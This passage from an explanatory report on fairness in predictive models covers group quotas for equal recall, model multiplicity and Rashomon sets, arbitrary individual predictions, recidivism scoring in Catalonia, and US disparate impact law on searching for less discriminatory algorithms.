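| 3 | No | 40% | No | 20% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | Yes | 30% |
| 5 | No | 60% | Yes | 40% |
| 6 | Yes | 80% | No | 40% |

Suppose the nine highest scores belong to the first six pupils in group A and the first three in group B. With one cut-off for everyone, six of the nine selected pupils left school, a precision of 67%. Recall is 80% in group A and 20% in group B.

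The merged list starts with B's first pupil, at 10%. A's first pupil and B's second and third follow at 20%, then B's fourth at 30%. The last four places go to A's second and third pupils and B's fifth and sixth, all at 40%. This makes the quotas three for A and six for B. Recall is now 40% in both groups, and precision is still six out of nine. Group A has lost three places and group B has gained three. In each case, two of the three pupils left school and one stayed.

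Recall never falls as a programme moves down a ranking, so apart from ties, only one division of the $k$ places equalizes it. Other methods that adjust scores after training must produce the same list, provided they know each person's group and keep the order within groups. Rodolfa and colleagues point this out for Menon and Williamson's rule and for a general method by Celis and colleagues. Applied to recall, the latter gives a person in group $g$ with features $x$ the score

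$$\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_g}{P(G=g,\,Y=1)}\Big)\,P(Y=1\mid x)-\frac12,$$

where $\lambda_g$ sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket is the same for everyone in the group, so the formula stretches the group's scores without reordering them.

Quotas that equalize recall in one year's records may fail to do so the next year. To test this, Rodolfa and colleagues used three successive cohorts. They trained models on the oldest cohort, used the middle cohort to choose a model and set the quotas, and retrained the chosen model with the middle cohort included. They then applied the model and the quotas to the newest cohort. They repeated this procedure at several points in time. They carried over quotas instead of score cut-offs because scores drift, and an old cut-off could select more people than the programme can serve.

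### The Los Angeles case

The method comes from an earlier project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, described in *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020). The office wanted to prepare individual social service plans for 150 people likely to return to the criminal justice system, as an alternative to ordinary sentencing. Its records covered 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking, of whom 4.4% had a new case or booking within six months. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 did.

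That list under-represented Hispanic people relative to their share of those who returned. Equalizing recall within the 150 places lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correctly chosen people to 106.

The office could also keep everyone on the original list and add people from the groups it reached less often. Bringing every group up to the highest recall, 0.81%, would take 218 places, so the office would have to prepare 68 more plans.

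The researchers also offered the office an alternative target, recall proportional to each group's base rate. They reasoned that equal recall would improve outcomes at the same rate in every group and so preserve existing disparities, while proportional recall would narrow them over time. Both arguments assume that the plans help each group equally. Meeting the proportional target required either 228 places or, with 150 places, the same two-point loss of precision.

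### Results on later cohorts

In their first experiment on the Johnson County data, Rodolfa and colleagues applied quotas to every model they had trained and tested the models on a single later cohort. Every model had a significant racial disparity before the quotas were applied. The quotas changed precision by an average of −0.0006, equivalent to less than one person across 500 places. The standard deviation was 0.0087, or about four people, so many of the models must have gained precision.

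They then compared the best models with and without quotas in all four settings. Without quotas, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. With quotas, the ratios moved close to parity. Precision did not differ significantly between the models with and without quotas (p = 0.84 in Johnson County, 0.47 in San Jose, 0.71 in El Salvador and 0.83 for DonorsChoose).

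Rodolfa and colleagues also tried *composite models*, which use the best-performing model for each group and then divide the places by quota. These were about as precise as a single model but less reliable at equalizing recall for small groups. In Johnson County, Hispanic people make up about 11% of each cohort. With so few people, a model's precision for them can be overestimated, which makes their quota too small to reach the target recall. The problem was worst when the programme had few places. When the researchers resampled the data to vary the Hispanic share from 5% to 38%, composite models did as well as single models once the share passed 20%.

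Several other ways of reducing disparities did much worse in the same four settings. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared them:

| Method | Effect on the recall disparity and on precision |
|---|---|
| Removing the group attribute from the data | Smaller disparity in El Salvador and DonorsChoose, no change in San Jose, slightly larger in Johnson County |
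| Resampling the training data, in six ways | Some versions helped in El Salvador and DonorsChoose, none achieved parity in the other two |
| Constraining recall during training | Slightly smaller disparity in three settings, clearly larger in El Salvador |
| Choosing a fairer model from those already trained | Parity for DonorsChoose at the cost of nearly half the precision, no improvement in San Jose |
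| Group quotas | Parity in most cases, with negligible loss of precision |

The training constraint failed because it equalizes recall at the model's decision boundary, usually a score of about 0.5. A programme with 500 places has its cut-off elsewhere in the ranking, where the constraint does not guarantee equal recall. In the Johnson County data, the top 500 from a constrained model were no more balanced than the top 500 from an ordinary one.

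### Why so little precision was lost

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited places and similar predictive power across groups kept the loss of accuracy small, but they leave testing both ideas to later work.

Having few places helps keep the loss of accuracy small because the cut-off then falls at high scores, where many people have the outcome. Equalizing recall means replacing people just above the cut-off in one group with people just below it in the other. If most of these people have the outcome, a few replacements are enough.

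Suppose a programme with 500 places correctly selects 180 people from group A and 120 from group B, a precision of 60%. If equal numbers of people in each group have the outcome, recall is 50% higher in group A. Suppose also that people at the cut-off have a 50% chance of the outcome, and that near the cut-off each group has ten people per percentage point of probability. Moving 60 places from group A to group B raises group A's cut-off to 56% and lowers group B's to 44%. On average, group A loses 31.8 correct selections and group B gains 28.2, so both have 148.2 and recall is equal, while precision falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

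If people at the cut-off had a 20% chance instead, the programme would have to exchange 150 people, and precision would fall by 4.5 points. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because low scores are usually more common than high ones, so the cut-offs would not have to move as far.

Rodolfa and colleagues therefore expect quotas to reduce precision more in programmes with more places. In Johnson County, however, quotas left precision essentially unchanged at every programme size they tried.

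Similar predictive power across groups matters because, to reach equal recall, a programme has to search further down the ranking of a group whose needs the model identifies poorly. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, compared the Johnson County model's error rates by race at all cut-offs. The rates were similar near the top of the ranking, but further down the model was less accurate for Black people than for white or Hispanic people. Equal recall could therefore require giving up more accuracy if the county expanded its outreach or aimed it at people with medium risk.

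The same paper reports a randomized trial of where outreach works best. The county offered outreach to people with high, medium and low scores and compared them with similar people who received only the existing services. In the high-risk tier, outreach raised the share who used the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16%. The share arrested fell by 6 points, from 24%, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.10). Effects on arrests and jail time in the other tiers were small and inconsistent. These results support continuing to offer outreach to the people ranked highest, where the model's accuracy differs least by race. The trial did not use recall quotas, which the researchers planned to add when the county deployed the system.

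When a model predicts much better for one group, scarce places can make equal recall extremely costly. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that the loss can be unbounded. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with the outcome, and a programme has 100 places. In group A, the model finds 100 people with an 80% chance of the outcome. In group B, it cannot tell anyone apart, so everyone has a 10% chance. Without a constraint, all the places go to group A and the programme reaches 80 people with the outcome. Equal recall requires

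$$0.8\,x=0.1\,(100-x),$$

where $x$ is the number of places for group A. The solution is about 11, which leaves 89 places for group B, and the programme reaches only 18 people with the outcome. If the chances are $a$ in group A and $b$ in group B, the constraint divides the number reached by $(a+b)/2b$, which grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

Under equal recall, most of the places go to the group whose need the model predicts least accurately, because each place there is less likely to go to someone in need. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this happens more generally when base rates are equal and the model identifies more high-risk people in one group than in the other. Equal recall then favours the less predictable group even more than demographic parity would.

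They propose a milder criterion, *achievable equal opportunity*. For each group, it compares the number of people with the outcome whom the programme reaches with the number it could reach by giving that group every place. In the example, those maximums are 80 and 10, and dividing the places evenly reaches half of each, or 45 people in total. With two groups, the criterion always preserves at least half of the unconstrained total if the programme can use a separate selection rule for each group. However, people with the outcome in group A are still eight times as likely to get a place as those in group B.

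### How strong the evidence is

The p-values show only that differences of the observed size would be common if quotas did not reduce accuracy, so they do not rule out a real loss. With five cohorts, the El Salvador test could easily miss one. The ten Johnson County cohorts also provide less information than ten independent cohorts would. Lamba and colleagues list them at four-month intervals, but the outcome covers bookings over twelve months, so neighbouring cohorts share much of their follow-up period.

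The small size of the measured differences is better evidence that little accuracy was lost than the significance tests are. Whether a loss is negligible is still a judgement about the programme. In a programme with 10,000 places, a loss of one percentage point means that 100 pupils who would have left school lose their places to pupils who would have stayed. A test of whether the loss is below a limit set in advance would be more useful to a ministry than a test of whether any difference exists.

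Carnegie Mellon University publicized the study with Ghani's remark that "You actually can get both." Four examples refute the assumption that fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers drew three of them from their own projects and modelled the fourth on the same kind of problem. All four programmes offer help, so the main harm is missing someone in need. A court deciding whom to detain would worry more about false positives, and the study did not measure how much equalizing those would reduce accuracy.

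Updating the quotas may be harder than setting them. If outreach prevents some people from returning to jail, the records no longer show that they were at risk, and recall becomes hard to measure. The Los Angeles project avoided this problem because its plans took effect only after a person had returned with a new case.

The law may also forbid group quotas. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) examined a single cut-off for everyone under a hard limit on places. Their method finds the cut-off with the lowest weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the recall gap, then raises it if too many people would qualify. The limit on places determined the final cut-off in more than 80% of the configurations they tested. In those cases, giving fairness more weight could not widen access for the group with lower recall, because the same ranking with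 the same number of places selects the same people. Changing who is selected without quotas requires a model that ranks people differently.

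## Equally accurate models with different disparities

A developer whose most accurate model has a large disparity may be able to find another model that is about as accurate and has a smaller disparity. Most prediction problems have many models of similar accuracy that make different predictions about individuals, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to it in 2001 in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. A *Rashomon set* contains every model whose accuracy is within a stated margin of a reference model's.

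Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) applied the idea to fairness in *Model Multiplicity*. They argue that a developer who can choose among equally accurate models can pick the one with the smallest disparity, while one who looks only at accuracy may pick one of the worst. A later review, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), gives their paper a special place in the field. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that people often assume machine learning finds a unique solution to a prediction problem, and therefore that reducing a disparity must lower accuracy.

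The number of errors a model makes does not determine whom they affect. The first invented classifier makes 200 errors in each group of 1,000 and selects 500 people in group A and 380 in group B. Another classifier might miss 160 people in group A and wrongly select 40, which is also 200 errors, but select only 380 people there. If its results for group B were the same, the 12-point selection gap would disappear and accuracy would stay at 80%. Recall in group A would fall from 80% to 68%, however, so an agency that cared about recall parity would prefer the first classifier. Whether the second classifier is attainable depends on the features and cannot be inferred from the first one's accuracy.

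### Where multiplicity comes from

Noise in the outcomes is one reason different models can be almost equally accurate. If 55% of applicants with a certain record repay their loans, a model that predicts repayment for all of them is right only slightly more often than one that predicts default.

Small differences in accuracy are hard to detect in a finite sample. Suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 test cases, and one of them is right in 55 of the 100. Its measured accuracy is one percentage point higher, but two equally accurate models that disagreed this often would show a gap at least that large by chance in more than a third of samples. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof by Paes and colleagues that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

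After fixing the outcome to predict, developers still decide which features and records to use and what type of model to train. Many methods also start from random numbers. Other choices would have led to different models of similar accuracy.

Two models can make identical predictions for different reasons. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that make the same prediction for every applicant, but explanations attribute one model's predictions to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. Removing an objectionable feature may therefore leave a disparity unchanged.

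Higher accuracy does not necessarily reduce multiplicity. The Bayes-optimal classifier is unique except in its decisions about people whose probability is exactly one half, and Black and colleagues prove that as a model's error approaches the minimum, its decisions must approach those of the Bayes-optimal classifier. They argue that most real models are too far from the optimum for this to matter. Developers often raise accuracy by using more flexible models, whose predictions depend more on chance in training, so more accurate models can disagree with each other more.

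### Searching for the fairest model

Dai and colleagues measured how much disparity an organisation could remove within a given accuracy margin. They define a model by its list of yes-or-no decisions about $N$ people, which makes $2^N$ models possible. Starting from the Bayes-optimal decisions, they describe every other model by a *flip vector*, in which $\theta_i$ is 1 if the model reverses the decision about person $i$ and 0 if it does not. Reversing a decision loses $w_i=|2p_i-1|$ correct decisions on average, the price derived earlier. A model belongs to the Rashomon set for the margin $\varepsilon$ if

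$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i w_i\le\varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 people and a margin of half a percentage point, the flips can lose at most five correct decisions in total. That allows 50 flips among people whose probability of the outcome is 0.55, but only about five among people whose outcomes are almost certain.

Finding the fairest model in the set is a *knapsack problem*, which means choosing the most valuable collection of items within a weight limit. The items here are flips, where a flip's weight is the accuracy it loses and its value is how much it narrows the gap between the groups. Knapsack problems can be very hard, but this one is easy for demographic parity because useful flips have only two possible values. If group A has the higher selection rate, rejecting a selected member of A narrows the gap by one divided by the size of A, and selecting a rejected member of group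 B narrows it by one divided by the size of B. The algorithm sorts each group's useful flips by weight, takes the lightest ones, and checks how best to divide the margin between the groups.

For recall and false positive rates, a flip's value also depends on the person's probability, so the algorithm takes flips in order of value per unit of weight. The resulting model may fall short of the best possible one, but the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

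For demographic parity, taking the lightest flips amounts to raising one group's threshold and lowering the other's, which is the rule that Zeng and colleagues derived. Dai and colleagues were in effect tracing the fairness-accuracy frontier on three datasets:

| | German Credit | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 46,443 | 184,308 |
| Outcome | High credit risk | Income over $50,000 | At least one day in hospital that year |
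| Base rates | Women 35.2%, men 27.7% | Women 11.2%, men 30.9% | Aged 60 or over 19.6%, others 10.6% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 73.7% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy given up to remove the selection gap | 0.4 points | Slightly over 2 points | Under 0.5 points |

For comparison, Dai and colleagues drew models at random from the same sets, giving every model an equal chance. They used Gibbs sampling because tossing a coin for each person would almost always produce a model outside the margin. The sampler starts with the Bayes-optimal decision for everyone and revisits one person at a time. If flipping that person's decision would keep the model within the margin, a coin toss determines the decision. Otherwise, the person keeps the Bayes-optimal decision. After many passes, this gave 950 models for each margin. They also trained 1,000 logistic regressions with varied settings, as a company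 might, and kept those within the margin.

At the same margin, the random models were far less fair than the best one. In German Credit, taking the fairest of 40 random models within a two-point margin would cut the disparity by about 46%, whereas the search removed all of it with a loss of 0.4 points. In Heritage Health, random draws hardly helped, though drawing only from the logistic regressions worked somewhat better. Random flips do little because their probability depends on how uncertain a person's outcome is, not on whether the flip narrows the gap. In a large dataset, the effects of these flips average out, so nearly every random model has about the average disparity.

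### Which of these models training can reach

Most models in these sets are arbitrary lists of decisions that no training method would produce, and they may even treat people with identical records differently. This is a greater problem for the random draws than for the search. Dai and colleagues prove that in large datasets a typical random model uses nearly the whole margin, while their logistic regressions used on average only 40% of it in German Credit, 15% in Adult and 2% in Heritage Health. The random draws therefore don't represent well the models that ordinary development produces. By contrast, the fairest model under demographic parity is a pair of thresholds, which an organisation could apply if it is allowed to treat the groups differently.

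A harder problem is that nobody knows the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues estimated each person's probability with a logistic regression trained on other people's records, then calculated both accuracy and disparity from the estimates. If the estimates place too many people near one half, removing a disparity appears to reduce accuracy less than it really does. They also repeated the analysis with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and report very similar results. This check is weak for German Credit, because XGBoost was right only 69.4% of the time, and predicting low risk for everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

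The Heritage Health result is also less impressive than it looks. Only 14% of people in the data went to hospital, so predicting that nobody will go is right 86% of the time. That rule has no disparity and is only about 0.4 points less accurate than the logistic regression. It is about three points less accurate than XGBoost, which reached 88.8%, so the similar result with XGBoost is better evidence that the search found something useful.

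In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the selections that real training methods find with all the selections that would be equally good for a programme with limited places. They simulated a hospital programme that chooses among 1,000 patients and counts a patient as qualified if they will have enough chronic illnesses in the following year. They varied the models in four ways and kept those with nearly the same validation loss. The table shows the results when there are 250 places and 32% of patients are qualified. The last column gives the ratio of the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients to the average among selected white patients, in the fairest selection found. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

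| What varied | Models | Different selections | Illness ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 |
| Sample of training records | 997 | 997 | 1.12 |
| Order of training records | 959 | 75 | 1.19 |
| Model weights, changed deliberately | 999 | 54 | 1.18 |

All four methods chose qualified patients about 87% of the time. Jain and colleagues constructed a selection with equal precision and a ratio of 0.86, and concluded that the usual methods miss many fairer selections. But they built it from the patients' actual future illnesses, much as Bell and colleagues had used known outcomes. The difference between 0.86 and 1.12 therefore reflects both the weakness of the search methods and the use of information unavailable to any model. Their finding that hundreds of models can yield only a few dozen selections does not depend on that comparison, and it shows that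 counting models can exaggerate how much choice a programme has.

### How multiplicity fits the theorems

These results are consistent with the theorems on how much accuracy is lost under a fairness constraint. An optimal classifier's decisions can change without lowering accuracy only for people whose probability of a positive outcome is exactly one half. Reducing disparity further requires either accepting a loss of accuracy within the allowed margin or starting with a model that is less accurate than the optimum.

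A small loss of accuracy can remove a large disparity because flipping the decisions closest to the threshold barely lowers accuracy. In German Credit, the search closed a gap of 14.9 points by flipping 11.6% of decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men. This required an accuracy loss of 0.4 points, close to the 0.48 points that the earlier formula predicts for groups of those sizes if the density near the threshold is 1.

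Researchers define "equally accurate" differently. Black and colleagues mean accuracies that are functionally indistinguishable, such as 97.8989% and 97.8990%. Dai and colleagues allow margins of up to two points. On the Adult dataset, a two-point loss raises the error rate from 15.6% to 17.6%, or one extra error for every eight the model already made. Dai and colleagues advise companies to search with the largest margin their business can accept and to expect to use all of it. A company that follows this advice still trades accuracy for fairness, within a limit it set in advance.

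If the model in use is less accurate than the optimum, it may be possible to reduce its disparity without losing accuracy. The lender in the earlier example could even gain accuracy by switching to the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds. If its model later came close to the optimum, reducing disparity would lower accuracy, as the theorems show.

In practice, nobody knows how far a model is from the optimum. A developer can truthfully report that a model was the most accurate of those tried, but this doesn't show that its disparity was necessary.

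### Arbitrary decisions about individuals

The freedom to choose among models also makes individual decisions harder to justify. Black and colleagues ask why a person should be refused a loan when an equally accurate model would have approved it. Such cases are common in the sets that Dai and colleagues studied. With a two-point margin, a random model reversed an average of 12% of the Bayes-optimal decisions in German Credit, 7% in Adult and 5% in Heritage Health. For large datasets, they prove that the probability of a reversal is

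$$q(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{Cw}},$$

where $w$ is the price of the flip and $C$ gets smaller as the margin grows. In German Credit at a two-point margin, $C$ is roughly 6.4. The probability is then 50% for someone at exactly one half, 35% for someone at 0.55 and 7% for someone at 0.70. A larger margin therefore exposes people with fairly predictable outcomes as well as borderline cases.

Not everyone regards this as an injustice. Black and colleagues discuss Creel and Hellman's view that arbitrary decisions are a problem mainly when many institutions use the same model, because a person it rejects is then rejected by all of them. Black and colleagues are more concerned about choices that nobody has considered. On that view, picking a model for its small disparity is less arbitrary than accepting whichever one a random seed produced, because the developer can give a reason for it. That reason explains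 the choice of model, but a rejected applicant may still want to know why the choice went against them.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun) found that models for predicting recidivism could perform almost equally well and still give "wildly conflicting predictions". In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained models on different samples of the same data and measured each person's *self-consistency*, the probability that two such models give that person the same prediction. On standard fairness benchmarks, the models' predictions for some people were split almost evenly. After the researchers accounted for this variance, most of the benchmarks showed little disparity, even without any fairness method. A disparity measured on a single trained model may therefore be due partly to chance in the selection of its training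 sample.

### When fairness methods add to the disagreement

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that models can disagree more under a fairness constraint, even though the constraint rules some models out. In the paper's simplest example, a model selects everyone whose single feature exceeds a cut-off, which is the same for both groups. The most accurate cut-off is 0, but its error rates differ between the groups by an average of 0.15. If the limit is 0.10, the developer can satisfy it by moving the cut-off in either direction. The two new cut-offs are equally accurate and equally fair, but they treat everyone between them differently. The choice arises because both groups must share a cut-off. If each group could have its own, there would usually be a single best pair.

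Long and colleagues also trained ten versions of each model with different random seeds and applied several existing fairness methods to them. In data on US high-school students, the original models mostly made the same predictions. After one of the methods was applied, predictions were stable across the versions for about half of the students but close to a coin toss for 20%. In data on Brazilian college entrance exams, fairness methods reduced the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and accuracy from 67% to 66%, but two of the methods made many individuals' scores much less stable. A third method produced models that agreed about 90% of people, so the instability depends on the method. Weak and strong versions of the same constraint produced about the same amount of instability.

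Part of the increase may come from the measure used, which is the standard deviation of a person's score across models. The paper notes that the fairness methods push scores towards 0 and 1. A decision that flips because the score moves from 0.45 to 0.55 adds little to this measure, while a flip from 0.05 to 0.95 adds much more. Some people's decisions may therefore have already been unstable before the fairness method was applied, but with little effect on the measure.

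Long and colleagues also prove that a fairness criterion sets no useful limit on how much models can disagree. If five models are each wrong about a different fifth of every group, each model is equally accurate across groups, but every person gets a decision from one model that conflicts with the other four. They construct this worst case from the known outcomes.

### Recidivism scores in Catalonia

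Real models often make the same mistakes, so they disagree much less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo compiled records of 17,542 releases and trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor. Starting from accurate models, they searched for others whose error was at most one percentage point higher and whose error rates were as similar as possible across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This produced a pool of 78 models.

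Two models drawn at random from the pool made the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70%. The models agreed this often even though the points they assigned to individual risk factors varied widely. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo compare the observed agreement with the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people can agree on as few as 40% of them, if they are never wrong about the same person. With 78 such models, many errors must coincide, so average agreement cannot fall below 57%. The observed agreement was far above the minimum at every margin they tested.

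They suggest that the extra requirements may have helped. Every model had to have small gaps in error rates, and none could give a prisoner a higher score for making progress in rehabilitation. Long and colleagues found the reverse, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the fairness constraints. The pool also came from ten runs of one search procedure, so models outside it might disagree more.

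To settle the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns. They appeal to the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. On the 2019 releases, they compared this policy with models trained without the fairness search:

| | Single model, average of ten | Lowest score in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
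| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of better prediction, because only 29% of these people reoffended and predicting that nobody would reoffend is correct 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of recidivists and non-recidivists classified correctly, barely changed. The policy labels someone a likely recidivist only if all 78 models do, so it works much like a stricter threshold. Singh and Castillo compare it with ensembles, random choice and a highest-score policy, but not with a single model with a higher threshold. The policy also misses more people who reoffend, though far fewer than the current tool, which missed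 84%.

### Ensembles and other remedies

The usual remedy for disagreement between models is an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several models. Long and colleagues prove that the probability of two ensembles giving a person clearly different scores falls exponentially with the number of models in each. In their experiments, averaging 30 fairness-adjusted models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US data reduced instability to the level of the original models. The ensembles also stayed fair, although the theory does not guarantee this.

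Small ensembles can still disagree about people near the threshold, and models that agree can all be wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, therefore combine an ensemble with human review, sending a case to an expert when the average score is close to the threshold or the models' predictions are sensitive to small changes in the input. Cooper and colleagues similarly let an ensemble abstain when its members disagree too much. Both approaches need enough staff to decide the cases that the models do not.

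Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, edit the models' predictions to reduce disagreement between them. Their procedure finds the two models that disagree most, checks which is less accurate where they disagree, and moves that model's predictions towards the recorded outcomes and the average of all the models. They report that this often reduces disagreement almost to zero while keeping accuracy competitive. An optional first step changes the recorded outcomes of people whom the models confidently get wrong. That makes sense for clerical errors, but when outcomes are noisy, some people with a 10% risk do reoffend, and relabelling them makes reoffending look more predictable than it is.

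Greater consistency can also mean that the same people are excluded repeatedly. In the simulated hospital programme, any selection with the observed precision must leave out about a third of the qualified patients. Jain and colleagues found that between 15% and 30% of qualified patients, depending on how the models varied, never got a place under any model. Neither averaging the models nor choosing one at random, as Creel and Hellman suggest, would help these patients, because every model rejects them. A lottery among individual patients could help, but Singh and Castillo note that people affected by such decisions often dislike randomisation.

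An ensemble can also cancel the benefit of searching for a fairer model. If it averages over the whole Rashomon set, its disparity is likely to be close to that of a typical model in the set, which in the experiments by Dai and colleagues was far from the smallest available. Long and colleagues avoided this by averaging only models that already met the fairness constraint, and Singh and Castillo drew their pool from models with small gaps in error rates.

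## Finding and verifying a less discriminatory model

In the United States, the existence of an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity can decide a lawsuit. Civil rights statutes on employment, housing and credit forbid intentional discrimination, known as *disparate treatment*. People have also used them to challenge *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason. The disparity is usually a gap in selection rates. A disparate impact case has three steps:

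1. The plaintiff shows that the practice causes a disparity, such as a lower loan approval rate for women.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a business need, such as predicting default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would meet the need as well and that the defendant refuses to adopt it.

The last two steps depend on how much accuracy the lender would lose by narrowing the gap. If every model with a smaller gap predicts default much worse, the lender can call its model necessary and the plaintiff has no alternative to offer. If many applicants are near the threshold, closing a 10-point gap might lower accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The two sides would then argue whether that loss matters to the business.

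### A duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to look for alternatives before they deploy a model. Rejected applicants seldom have the data, money or computing power to build a rival model, whereas developers compare many candidate models anyway. Because of model multiplicity, a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it by accident. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) add that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up a fairer one of equal accuracy.

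The search would therefore become part of the defendant's proof in the second step. Black and colleagues cite appeals court decisions from the 1970s in which employers sometimes had to show that an apparent alternative was not workable. When Black and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on a duty to search for alternative algorithms. They think a reasonable search includes collecting or inferring group membership, testing for disparities before and after deployment, varying the development process, and adopting the better model. The company would also document why it stopped searching when it did.

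The claim that an alternative model almost always exists is weaker than it sounds. The example used to illustrate it has ten people and one error, which could fall on any of the ten. But many such distributions of errors match no model that anyone could train.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a financial-services blog's complaint that nobody had proposed any limit on the search. Federal guidance on cost has also shifted. In 2020 the US housing department wrote that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 it wrote that some added cost would not rule out an alternative.

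Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of what a business needs, since a lender may lose more from a default than from turning away a good customer. Black and colleagues reply that multiplicity persists under stricter definitions of performance, though each added requirement leaves fewer alternatives. They want companies to justify the definition they choose, because a company could otherwise reject any fairer model by pointing to revenue. The accepted margin of lost performance also matters, and a monitor who reviewed the online lender Upstart warned that a company with a very strict margin "would rarely if ever adopt less discriminatory models".

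Another worry is that consulting race or sex when choosing a model is itself disparate treatment. Black and colleagues answer that courts have approved of employers reviewing their practices and dropping unnecessary tests with discriminatory effects, but explicit racial quotas are unlawful. Choosing among models that ignore group membership is therefore probably legally safer than using group-specific thresholds, which treat applicants with identical records differently.

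### Enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have turned against disparate impact since Black and colleagues wrote. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the consumer-law group NCLC. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that took effect on July 21, 2026. HousingWire quotes the bureau as saying the act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability", which the bureau's regulation had recognized since 1977.

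The bureau's reason is that the credit act is worded differently from some other anti-discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree. The rule covers only the credit act. The main employment statute sets out disparate impact claims in its text, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

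Some states have asked firms to search for less discriminatory algorithms during development. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) lists guidance to this effect from New York's financial regulator (July 2024) and New Jersey's attorney general (January 2025). It also lists the CFPB, which has since changed its position.

### Why measured performance cannot define an alternative

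A court comparing two lending models can measure selection gaps among the people who applied after deployment, but it cannot yet measure the models' accuracy on them. Loans take years to repay, and the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The natural solution is to measure accuracy on the older development data and selection gaps on the newer applicants.

Laufer and colleagues show that this test fails. If no two applicants have identical records, a rule can approve every past applicant who repaid, reject every past applicant who defaulted, and approve every new applicant. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it.

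A court would reject such a rule, but no clear line separates it from ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant, also predicts its own training data perfectly, and a large neural network can do the same. Developers guard against this by testing on data held back from training. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff may have built the alternative using all the available data, leaving none for testing.

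Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can be *reasonably projected* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller selection gap. For two models of the same type, measuring both on representative data is usually enough to support that projection. If a plaintiff offers a complex neural network as an alternative to a simple logistic regression, the court must also consider whether the network has merely memorized the data.

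The choice of data also depends on the purpose of the case. Suppose two models look identical during development, the firm picks one, and data on new applicants then show that the other has a smaller gap. The firm could not have known this, so Laufer and colleagues would judge its past conduct on the development data alone. The newer data are relevant to deciding which model the firm should use from now on. Laufer and colleagues leave open how a court should reconcile these two aims.

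### Which combinations are possible

A firm might argue that different base rates make a disparity unavoidable. To test this defence, Laufer and colleagues map every possible combination of performance and selection gap for a population whose outcomes are known. They measure performance as *utility*, the true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times the false positive rate, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to false positives.

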